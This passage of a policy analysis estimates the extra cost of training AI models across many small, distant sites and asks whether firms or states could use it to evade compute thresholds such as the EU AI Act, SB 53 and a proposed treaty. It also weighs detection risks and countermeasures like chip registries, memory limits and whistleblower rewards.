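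Enough chips exist for a much larger network. At the end of 2025, the world had AI chips equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, and the largest datacentre held less than 2 per cent of them. Many chips outside the largest sites probably sit idle for long periods, but their owners would have to agree to lend them to the same run.

The Pluralis run gives some evidence of how many people volunteer for an open network. Over the 40 days, Pluralis received requests to join from 612 internet addresses and admitted only 208, mostly because it limited the number of volunteer machines to 60 at a time. If all 612 had each supplied one machine as productive as the run's average, together they would have delivered about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than 1/5,000 of Fairwater Atlanta's speed.

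## From lost efficiency to extra cost

Waiting, breakdowns and drifting replicas all have the same consequence for an owner with a deadline: the run needs more chips. The number it needs is

K = C / (F × t × U × G × E)

K is the number of chips, and C is the computation a single cluster would need for the same result. F is the speed of a chip that is running and has data to work on, and t is the length of the run. U is compute utilisation, and G is goodput. E is learning efficiency, which is 1 divided by the compute-equivalent penalty and equals 1 for a single cluster.

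Dividing the cost of a wide-area run by that of a single cluster gives the cost multiple:

cost multiple = p × U₀G₀ / (UGE) + s

Here U₀ and G₀ are the single cluster's utilisation and goodput, p is the price of the wide-area run's hardware relative to the single cluster's for the same speed, and s is the extra spending on networks and premises as a share of the single cluster's cost. Suppose prices and goodput are the same for both runs. The single cluster has 95 per cent utilisation, while the wide-area run has 90 per cent utilisation, a learning efficiency of 0.5 and extra spending of 5 per cent. The wide-area run then costs 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.5) + 0.05, or about 2.2, times as much as the single cluster.

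If each site can hold only a limited number of chips, a larger run needs more sites. When each site trains its own replica, adding sites lowers learning efficiency, so the owner needs still more sites to make up for the loss. Under the earlier rule that the penalty grows as M^0.24, M sites do the useful work of only M^0.76 sites. Doubling the useful work then takes 2.5 times as many sites, and increasing it tenfold takes 21 times as many.

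### The factors in Rahman's model

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds no clear measurements of how total cost changes with model size and distance, and recommends standard cost models in dollars. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) provides a simulated estimate. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. The paper featured in a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in July 2026.

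Rahman's simulator looks for the cheapest hardware that can complete a run of a given size under hard conditions. Every site is small enough to fall below the strictest reporting limit in the literature, connections carry 100 megabits per second with a delay of 100 milliseconds, and the run can last up to 740 days. The simulator multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor, η, to get the local-equivalent compute, which is what a single cluster would need to train a model of the same size equally well. This η plays the role of E above and has up to four parts:

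- **Rare synchronisation.** The factor is 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 local steps give about 0.91. This costs most runs 2 to 10 per cent of their compute.
- **Compression.** The factor is 0.99 for updates compressed 150-fold.
- **Number of replicas.** The factor ranges from 0.15 to 0.90. It falls as replicas multiply, but less so for large models, and causes most of the loss in most runs.
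- **Split models.** This factor applies only when several sites share one replica and have to compress the activations they exchange. With eight pipeline stages and cautious assumptions, it is about 0.56.

Rahman takes the compression factor of 0.99 from Covenant-72B. Most of the simulated runs take fewer than 20 local steps between merges. In small-model tests, Sarfi and colleagues found that updates as sparse as Covenant's did no harm at such short intervals, so the factor is plausible.

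A further factor, χ, accounts for overtraining, which is necessary because the sites have little memory. Multiplying local-equivalent compute by χ gives quality-adjusted compute, the compute a single cluster would need to train an equally good model if it could choose the best model size.

### Seven runs and their cost multiples

The table gives Rahman's results for seven sizes of run. The sizes between the powers of ten match the reported or estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-5. Rahman states only one multiple, about 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The other multiples, the single-cluster costs and the chip speeds are calculated from Rahman's figures. In the smallest run, $1.6 million buys machines that perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. A single cluster that loses no efficiency to distance would therefore cost about $1 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP.

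| Local-equivalent compute (FLOP) | Hardware cost | Single-cluster cost | Cost multiple | Learning efficiency (η) | Chip speed, share of maximum | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | $1 million | 1.6 | 0.80 | 40% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $6.3 million | $3.3 million | 1.9 | 0.60 | 40% | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | $10 million | 3.1 | 0.37 | 40% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
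| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $91 million | $21 million | 4.3 | 0.26 | 40% | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $441 million | $38 million | 12 | 0.15 | 40% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $2.3 billion | $66 million | 35 | 0.42 | 2.7% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | $100 million | 38 | 0.39 | 2.7% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The first multiple is too high because the simulator rounds the number of sites up to a whole number, which gives the smallest run about 30 per cent more compute than it needs. Without that rounding, the multiple would be 1.26.

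Up to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly all the extra cost comes from lost learning. Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the cost rises 19-fold, close to the 21-fold increase that the M^0.24 rule predicts. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, lost learning accounts for a factor of 6.6, and hardware that costs more for the same speed accounts for a further factor of 1.8.

In the two largest runs, several sites share each replica. There are more replicas than in the smaller runs, but they take only about a sixth as many local steps between merges, and learning efficiency recovers from 0.15 to about 0.4. However, the chips run at 2.7 per cent of their theoretical maximum, about a fifteenth of their speed in the smaller runs.

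The likely cause is that the chips wait for the network, though Rahman does not say so. Idle gaps in a short pipeline could waste perhaps half the time, far too little to explain a factor of 15. The simulator also splits the model in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, over connections of 10 megabits per second. That run has a tenth of the bandwidth of the 10²⁶ run, and its chips work at about a seventh of the speed, roughly as expected if the network limits them. A slowdown of this size is not unusual. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) reports that slow links between regions can make pipeline training take up to 24 times as long.

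Most of the $3.8 billion therefore comes from slow connections. If the chips never waited, the same run would cost about $250 million, or 2.5 times as much as on a single cluster. Eliminating the waiting would take connections of about 1.5 gigabits per second, assuming that speed rises in proportion to bandwidth.

### How much a faster connection saves

Rahman repeats the 10²⁵ run at other connection speeds. For the national averages, the table gives upload speeds from April 2026, which are much lower than download speeds. Each multiple is again the run's cost divided by the single-cluster cost of $10 million.

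| Bandwidth | Hardware cost | Cost multiple | Learning efficiency (η) | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | $2.8 billion | 280 | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 30 megabits per second | $119 million | 12 | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinese average (47 up) | $34 million | 3.4 | 0.33 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
| US average (57 up) | $31 million | 3.1 | 0.36 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 megabits per second | $31 million | 3.1 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
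| 300 megabits per second | $19 million | 1.9 | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 gigabit per second | $13 million | 1.3 | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |

The cost hardly changes between about 50 and 100 megabits per second, but rises very steeply below that range. Delay makes almost no difference.

Except at 10 megabits per second, the chips still run at about 40 per cent of their maximum. A slow connection reduces how much the model learns, rather than making the chips wait, because replicas have to take more local steps between merges. They take 61 steps at 30 megabits per second, compared with two at 1 gigabit. The synchronisation factor changes by only a few per cent over that range, so most of the difference in efficiency must come from the replica factor, which improves when there are fewer replicas and they merge more often.

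Experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues raise doubts about that improvement. They trained a 178-million-parameter model with AdamW on 16 replicas, merging after every step, and reached a loss of 2.969, compared with 2.880 for data parallelism. That gap is a compute-equivalent penalty of about 2, while Rahman's efficiency of 0.82 implies a penalty of about 1.2 for a similar number of replicas. The penalty is probably smaller for larger models. It also depends on the optimiser, since the same test showed no penalty when both methods used SPlus.

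A well-funded owner could pay for a connection faster than 100 megabits per second. Rahman considers the cost negligible compared with that of the hardware at each site, and a gigabit connection would save $18 million of the $31 million. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a multiple between 1.3 and 2 is therefore more realistic than 3, if the owner can get gigabit connections at every site and the other assumptions hold.

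### How far the estimates can be trusted

Rahman fits the main coefficients to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolates to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. He describes the extrapolations as generally pessimistic, but says the precise values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The quality-adjusted compute of one large run, for example, falls by 49 per cent with the cautious factor of 0.56 for an eight-stage pipeline.

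The model probably overstates the loss for small numbers of replicas. It implies a penalty of about 1.7 with seven or eight replicas, but Charles and colleagues measured a penalty of about 1.25 relative to data parallelism for a 2.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight replicas. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports that mixture-of-experts models using 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token performed about as well when trained with eight learners as with data parallelism.

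With more replicas, the estimate could be too high or too low. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Rahman's learning efficiency of 0.26 means a penalty of 3.9. Small-model experiments with similar numbers of replicas give penalties from about 2 to more than 7, depending on the method. Horoi and colleagues measured 7.1 with 64 replicas and ordinary DiLoCo. Their IsoLoCo method, which evens out the merged update, lowers that to about 2.1. A fairer figure for IsoLoCo is about 3.1, because a single cluster could also learn more by using the same outer step. If the penalty at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP were 2.4, as in the best results for 96 replicas, the hardware would cost about $57 million instead of $91 million.

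The time limit, which comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting, matters even more. If hardware, software and budgets improve quickly, a later run will overtake a long one before it finishes. Rahman calculates a limit of about 4.5 months at current rates of progress. The 740-day limit assumes that international restrictions have slowed progress a great deal, with software improving by 50 per cent a year instead of threefold. But the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP come from laws that already apply today, when no such restrictions exist.

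A shorter run needs more machines, and therefore more replicas. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in six months takes about as many machines as reaching 4 × 10²⁵ in two years, so it would cost at least $441 million at 100 megabits per second, compared with about $40 million for a single cluster. Cutting the run to six months raises the cost multiple from 3 to at least 11. Rahman notes that six-month runs could still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, though the owner would have to be willing to pay for the larger configurations.

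The largest runs may also lack enough text. Rahman assumes that the owner never has to repeat any and puts the requirement at tens of trillions of tokens. But the 6ND rule implies 235 trillion for the 10²⁶ run, which performs about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model with 180 billion parameters. Even the 10²⁵ run needs about 28 trillion. The public FineWeb collection has 15 trillion, and according to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on just over 30 trillion. A model learns less each time it sees the same text, so the largest runs would produce weaker models than the table suggests.

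Real sites may also work more slowly than simulated ones. Rahman treats Covenant-72B as confirmation of the simulation because its participants spent 94.5 per cent of each round computing. But Covenant's chips delivered about a fifth of their theoretical maximum, half the share that Rahman assumes. If that were typical of wide-area runs while single clusters reached 40 per cent, every multiple would double. The simulation also assumes that all sites finish at the same time and never break down. Rahman expects existing methods to deal with stragglers, and Google's results with Decoupled DiLoCo support this expectation for up to 16 large learners.

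The costs include servers and networking equipment but not electricity, staff or premises. Electricity use depends mainly on how many chips are running, so including it would change the multiple little for the smaller runs. An owner who can choose between regions might even save on power. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling* gives the example of moving work from Britain to cheaper regions in the United States and China. Including staff and premises would raise the multiple, because each additional site needs its own installation and maintenance. The increase would be greatest for the largest runs, since Rahman expects a run spread over hundreds of sites to need a much larger workforce than one datacentre.

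### Lower quality than the headline figures suggest

The figures of $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion refer to local-equivalent compute, which ignores overtraining. Overtraining hardly matters for the smallest run, but the 10²⁵ run trains on seven times the optimal amount of text for its model, which reduces its quality-adjusted compute to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10²⁶ run trains on 51 times the optimal amount, which reduces its quality-adjusted compute to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the amount estimated for GPT-4.

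A single cluster could match that last model's quality for about $21 million. Measured this way, the cost multiple rises from 3.1 to 4.8 for the 10²⁵ run and from 38 to about 180 for the 10²⁶ run.

These higher multiples overstate the cost for an owner who would have overtrained anyway, and Rahman calls the adjustment too pessimistic for moderate overtraining. Training on seven times the usual amount of text is within the range developers choose, but for a large model, 51 times is hard to explain except by a lack of memory.

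The table does not support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Even without the adjustment for overtraining, the largest run is equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025.

### Why linked datacentres pay so little extra

In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design, learning efficiency is 1, and waiting and the network together add about 5 per cent to the cost, so the cost multiple is about 1.05. Nvidia's test between Chicago and Virginia gives a similar value. Each site can hold the whole model, so lack of memory does not force the owner to overtrain.

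This low multiple depends on the project being large. Epoch AI estimates that laying fibre underground costs about $53,000 per kilometre, plus about $6,700 for enough fibre to carry 6 petabits per second. Digging makes up most of the cost, so a link with a tiny fraction of that capacity would cost almost as much. A 1,000-kilometre route would cost about $60 million, which is six times the price of a single cluster for the 10²⁵ run but only 0.025 per cent of the $240 billion cost of the 10-gigawatt design. The owner of a smaller project has to share existing lines and accept their limits.

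### What a legal threshold counts

According to Rahman's summary, the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP. Both limits count the operations used in training, regardless of how much the model learns from them, so an inefficient run crosses them with a weaker model than an efficient run would.

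Rahman's 10²⁵ run performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It passes the EU threshold a little over a third of the way through, when it has done work that would take a single cluster about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same distinction applies to the cost of crossing California's threshold. The $3.8 billion estimate is for a run equivalent to 10²⁶ FLOP in a single cluster, but merely performing 10²⁶ operations is far cheaper. The $91 million run performs about 8 × 10²⁵, so a run with slightly more hardware, costing about $110 million in total, would cross the threshold. The resulting model would be about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 8 or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

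Under rules that count only training operations, such a run makes little economic sense. For about $10 million in hardware, a developer could legally train on a single cluster, stop just short of 10²⁵ FLOP, and get a better model than the $31 million wide-area run produces. A $100 million single-cluster run stopped just short of 10²⁶ FLOP would provide nearly five times the quality-adjusted compute of the $3.8 billion run. Developers would lose these legal alternatives if a rule also restricted large clusters, or if it set the training limit too low for any permitted run to produce the model they want.

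## When secrecy would be worth the price to a firm or a state

A developer has a reason to use wide-area training only if secrecy is worth more to it than the extra cost. That depends largely on whether the rule it wants to avoid is a reporting requirement or a ban.

### Duties to report and outright bans

The EU AI Act (above 10²⁵ FLOP) and California's SB 53 (above 10²⁶) impose duties on developers but allow models of any size. Splitting the hardware among many buildings makes a training run harder to notice but doesn't change the developer's duties.

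The penalties differ widely. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million for a violation, according to Rahman. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A ban leaves the developer no legal way to get the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Owners would have to declare any group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will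 does not yet exist.

The treaty sets its limit at 16 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, because a group that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the treaty also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP, which an undeclared group of 16 chips would reach in about ten weeks at the same speed. Someone who only wants to improve a public model could therefore break this rule without wide-area training.

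Other proposed treaties set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists one that bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that ban it only above 10²⁷ but require a licence above 10²⁵. The extra cost of wide-area training deters evasion of the high limits much more than evasion of the low ones. By the earlier estimates, a run across small sites costs 1.6 times as much as a single cluster at 10²⁴ FLOP and 38 times as much at 10²⁶. However, a higher limit also lets developers legally train more capable models.

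### When spreading out pays

Suppose a developer has decided to break a rule and is choosing between one site and many. Spreading out pays only if

X < (p₀ − p₁) × L

X is the extra cost of hardware and secrecy, p₀ is the chance of detection with one site, p₁ is the chance with many sites, and L is the loss if caught.

At California's threshold, the extra hardware alone costs about $3.7 billion. Even if spreading out reduced the chance of detection from certainty to zero, the loss from being detected would have to exceed that amount for secrecy to be worthwhile, and a $1 million penalty is far smaller.

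At the EU threshold, the extra hardware needed to spread training across distant sites costs about $21 million. If spreading it out cuts the chance of detection from 100 to 7 per cent, doing so is worthwhile when the loss from being detected exceeds about $23 million. The maximum EU fine exceeds that amount for any company with a turnover above roughly $750 million.

The company could also comply, however, so secrecy is cheaper only if compliance would cost more than X + p₁L. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million and the expected fine is 7 per cent of that, or $21 million. Adding X brings the total to $42 million, so the duties attached to one model would have to cost more than that. With a gigabit connection at every site, the extra hardware costs about $3 million, but compliance would still have to cost more than $24 million.

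A company that sells its model has to reveal that the model exists. Customers and competitors can then test it, and a regulator can ask how much computation went into training it. If the company had hidden its machines, it would have to lie to the regulator to keep them secret.

Under a ban, the developer compares the secret run with having no model at all. If discovery means losing the model, the run is worthwhile only if

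(1 − p₁) × V > K + p₁L

The full cost of a secret training run at 10²⁵ FLOP is about $31 million in hardware. If the chance of discovery is 7 per cent and being caught costs $1 billion, the model has to be worth about $110 million to the developer if nobody finds out to justify the run. Many large companies could afford that risk, but a company would struggle to earn $110 million from a product it can't openly sell. The sum is a smaller obstacle for a state that wants the model for military or intelligence work.

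### How exposure grows with the number of sites

The 7 per cent comes from an illustration, not from measurement. Suppose each site has a chance q of being exposed in any year, independently of the others. Over t years, the chance that at least one of M sites is exposed is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(Mt)

Rahman's cheapest runs use 2 sites at 10²⁴ FLOP, 34 at 10²⁵ and 4,706 at 10²⁶. The table gives the chance of exposure over two years for three values of q.

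| Size of run (FLOP) | Sites | q = 0.01% a year | q = 0.1% a year | q = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 0.7% | 7% | 50% |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The largest run is almost certain to lose at least one site unless the yearly risk per site is far below 0.1 per cent. Even at 0.01 per cent, it has only a 39 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. At those odds, with hardware costing $3.8 billion, the model would have to be worth nearly $10 billion for the run to break even, before counting any punishment. The two smaller runs could well go unnoticed.

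Shortening the run can increase the risk of exposure. Rahman expects whistleblowers and investigators to catch more of the longer operations, which gives developers a reason to hurry. But a faster run needs many more sites, roughly 625 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in six months. Those sites would operate for a total of about 312 site-years, compared with 68 for the two-year run, and the chance of exposure would be 27 per cent instead of 7 per cent.

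The weakest assumption is that the risks are independent. Sites in one network share suppliers, managers and money, so they tend to be exposed together or not at all. For a given risk per site, this correlation lowers the chance that any site is exposed. In the extreme case, where either all the sites are exposed or none are, a network of 4,706 sites is no more likely to be discovered than a single site, and the two-year risk at q = 0.1 per cent is 0.2 per cent.

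However, a shared organisation creates risks that are not tied to any one site, since an accountant or a purchasing manager may know about the whole network. If the chance of a leak from the centre is 5 per cent a year, the two-year risk rises from 7 to 16 per cent for 34 sites, and from 0.4 to 10 per cent for two sites. Nearly all of the two-site risk then comes from the centre, so a small network gains less protection from its size than the table suggests.

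Finding one site does not necessarily stop the run. Rahman argues that evidence from a single inspected site can expose the others, but adds that a regulator may be unable to prove that the site belongs to a larger operation. If only half of all discoveries led to the rest of the network, the risk of the whole network being exposed would fall from 7 to 3 per cent for 34 sites, but would still be 99 per cent for 4,706 sites.

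### Smaller runs, other countries and hidden datacentres

Secretly splitting training across distant sites is also worthwhile only if it works better than other ways of avoiding a rule. If the rule limits only the number of training operations, the smaller legal run described earlier is the better choice, unless no permitted run could produce the model the developer wants.

Moving abroad does little to avoid the EU law, which covers any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. To escape the law, the company would have to give up its European customers. The proposed treaty would also affect countries that don't join. Scher and colleagues want export controls to keep AI chips out of those countries, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a dangerous project.

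Export controls matter more for wide-area training than for ordinary training, because a less efficient run needs more chips. Kryś and colleagues expect these controls to remain useful, since the new methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need.

The controls have not stopped smuggling, however. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the 10²⁶ run would need only about 75,000. They do not estimate what buyers paid, but any premium would add to the cost of the run. If smuggled chips raised the whole hardware bill by half, the 10²⁵ run would cost $46 million instead of $31 million, and its cost multiple would rise from 3.1 to 4.6. Dealing with smugglers would also raise the chance of exposure, because it creates new witnesses.

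A developer could also rent chips from several cloud companies and keep each order below the level that triggers a report. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting up payments to avoid checks for money laundering. No cloud company sees the whole run, so detection depends on the companies sharing information about their customers. Kryś and colleagues think work on customer checks is moving too slowly to deal with the problem, although they are unsure how often anyone would try compute structuring.

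The closest alternative to a scattered network is a single undeclared datacentre. Apart from the expense of secrecy, it costs no more than a legal cluster, but it puts all the chips in one place, where investigators may notice them.

Larger datacentres are easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal datacentres that draw more than 10 megawatts, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, because the cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. The evidence comes from one open-source project, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that threshold. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but say it is unclear whether they could find sites with 1,000.

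These estimates are for buildings that nobody is trying to hide. If sites are deliberately concealed, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

On Rahman's assumptions, a single cluster of only about 2,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so this cluster would draw about 2.6 megawatts, well below what satellites can reliably detect. A developer in a hurry would be easier to find, because finishing in 4.5 months, the longest sensible run at current rates of progress, would take about 11,000 chips.

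At 10²⁶ FLOP, a single undeclared datacentre would therefore cost far less than thousands of small sites and, on most assumptions, be less likely to be discovered. The choice is closer at 10²⁵ FLOP. In the illustration, 34 small sites have the same two-year risk of discovery as one larger site with a yearly risk of 3.4 per cent. If the larger site's yearly risk is lower than that, spreading out is both more expensive and riskier.

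Small sites keep one advantage under the treaty, which is that violations are harder to prove. An undeclared datacentre with 2,000 chips is illegal in itself, so finding it proves a violation, but owning 16 chips would be legal, and inspectors would have to show what the owner used them for.

### What a firm would have to hide

A firm in a market economy leaves records when it buys equipment, hires people and pays bills. Rahman thinks purchases worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars are easy to detect. Investigators already look for bank customers who split up large transactions, and they could check hardware purchases the same way.

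In the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that fears about decentralised training were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough datacentre capacity to train a frontier model, and that governments could easily track those companies' chip purchases. They also expected each site to remain too large to keep secret, and the fibre between sites to require visible construction.

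Their last two points hold for linked datacentres but not for the runs that Rahman simulates, which use small sites and ordinary internet lines. The argument about purchases holds for the largest runs, since few buyers can spend $3.8 billion on chips without attracting attention. It is weaker at 10²⁵ FLOP, because that run needs only about 540 chips and Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million. Transformer also warned that the problem could grow as developers spend more of their computation on reinforcement learning, which needs less communication between sites.

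Epoch AI doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough chips for frontier models this decade. It also thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the internet, because they can afford more efficient datacentres. This is good evidence about start-ups and volunteer networks, which must persuade other people to contribute, but weaker evidence about a rich company or a government that buys its own hardware. Epoch AI also concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate, if enforcement relies on large datacentres.

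Staff may be a bigger problem for a firm than hardware. A scattered network needs many more workers than a single site, and Rahman points out that each of them could report the network. If every site needs one extra worker at $150,000 a year, the wages over two years come to about $10 million for 34 sites, which is half the cost of the extra hardware, and $1.4 billion for 4,706 sites.

The firm also has to keep those people loyal after the run ends. An employee who leaves can still report the run years later, and the firm would then face the penalty when its model may already be out of date.

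### Why a state has more reason to hide and less reason to spread out

A government can pay for a training run from a secret budget, order its staff to keep quiet and refuse access to foreign inspectors. It may also value the model far more than a company would, particularly if its rivals have agreed not to build one. The cost of wide-area training is therefore a weak deterrent, and a large state could afford even $3.8 billion.

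Yet a state also has the best chance of keeping a single large site secret, because it has guarded military land and controls the local authorities who would otherwise ask questions. Using one site avoids both the learning lost in wide-area training and the need to trust thousands of people. A state would probably prefer wide-area training only if it expected rivals to find or destroy any large site, or if it could not gather the chips in one place.

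The main danger to a state comes from other states. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI chips to their owners. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on hidden capacity, but it is still more than ten times the number of chips needed for the 10²⁶ run.

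Under the draft treaty, a state caught training in secret could face sanctions, attempts to disrupt its project and the collapse of the agreement. If the other members then resumed training, the state that cheated might lose the lead it had hoped to gain. These losses could be much larger than any fine, so even a modest chance of exposure may deter a state that values the agreement.

Scher and colleagues would let members demand inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country per year. But every member of the treaty's executive council would have to agree to each inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other side could still draw conclusions from a refusal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*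 that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state does not cooperate.

Baker, Heim and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that no agreement has to rely on a single method. One uses security features built into the chips. Two would use external devices, one to tap the network between chips and the other to measure signals such as power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect violations on its own, including large scattered collections of chips.

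The three layers that depend on people could start soon, while the technical ones need substantial research before they are secure. Suppose each human layer has an even chance of detecting a secret run. If they failed independently, at least one would detect it 1 − 0.5³ = 88 per cent of the time. But a state that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit informants. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three layers unclear.

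### What countermeasures add to the price and the risk

Some countermeasures raise the cost of a secret run, and others make it more likely to be exposed. Rahman rates six of them by judgement rather than measurement, recommending the first four in the table and rejecting the other two.

| Countermeasure | Against firms and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
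| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory per site | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Earlier proposals measured clusters only by their computing speed, but a site's memory determines how large a model it can train. Rahman recommends also limiting each undeclared site to 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and the current treaty text includes that limit. The limit would raise the cost of the 10²⁵ FLOP training run by about 50 per cent, to $46 million.

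The same limit has a larger effect on quality. Rahman estimates that the developer would need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, which would raise the cost several-fold rather than by half. With 170 sites instead of 34, the illustrative chance of exposure over two years rises from 7 to 29 per cent. However, Rahman's cheapest runs at 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already comply with the limit, so it would not make either of them more expensive. It mainly helps against runs between those sizes.

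**Smaller permitted sites.** *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters if a memory limit is not enough, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100s as a possible limit. By the earlier rule that M sites do the useful work of M^0.76 sites, halving the size of each site would require about 2.5 times as many sites for the same useful work and raise the hardware cost by about 25 per cent. But inspectors would have to track many more owners, and Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

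The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers who report financial crime 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman wants a scheme like this for unauthorised training runs.

Rewards could do more to deter secret training than measures that only make hardware more expensive. In the earlier example of a ban, with a loss of $1 billion if caught, the 10²⁵ run paid off when the model was worth about $110 million. Raising both the cost and the number of sites by 50 per cent increases that threshold to about $160 million. If rewards instead raised the yearly risk of detection per site from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the model would have to be worth about $450 million. But when rewards are a share of the penalty, small penalties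 mean small rewards. Thirty per cent of SB 53's maximum penalty is $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

**Chip registries.** A registry would record each chip's owner and every transfer. It is feasible for new chips because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Like export controls, a registry affects a wide-area run more than a run in a single cluster.

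Most chips already in use lack a way to prove their location, and owners could decline any update that added one. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until the old chips wear out, a developer could combine them with registered ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents a more fundamental objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computation is "just distributed computing". Controlling it would therefore mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. His argument is too strong while frontier training depends on specialised chips from a handful of factories. It would be more convincing if developers could train dangerous models on consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

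**Inspections.** Inspectors need good information about where to look. If they chose 20 buildings a year at random from a million ordinary commercial ones, they would have a 9 per cent chance each year of finding at least one of 4,706 sites, and less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one of 34. Sales records, registries and tips from staff make inspections far more useful. Rahman also recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time, because newer training methods can continue after losing a few.

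**Internet controls.** Capping internet speeds would make secret training runs much more expensive, but it would also harm every household and business. *The Closing Window* raises the possibility of internet providers looking for suspicious transfers, but concedes that competent adversaries might evade them. Rahman expects such monitoring to achieve little.

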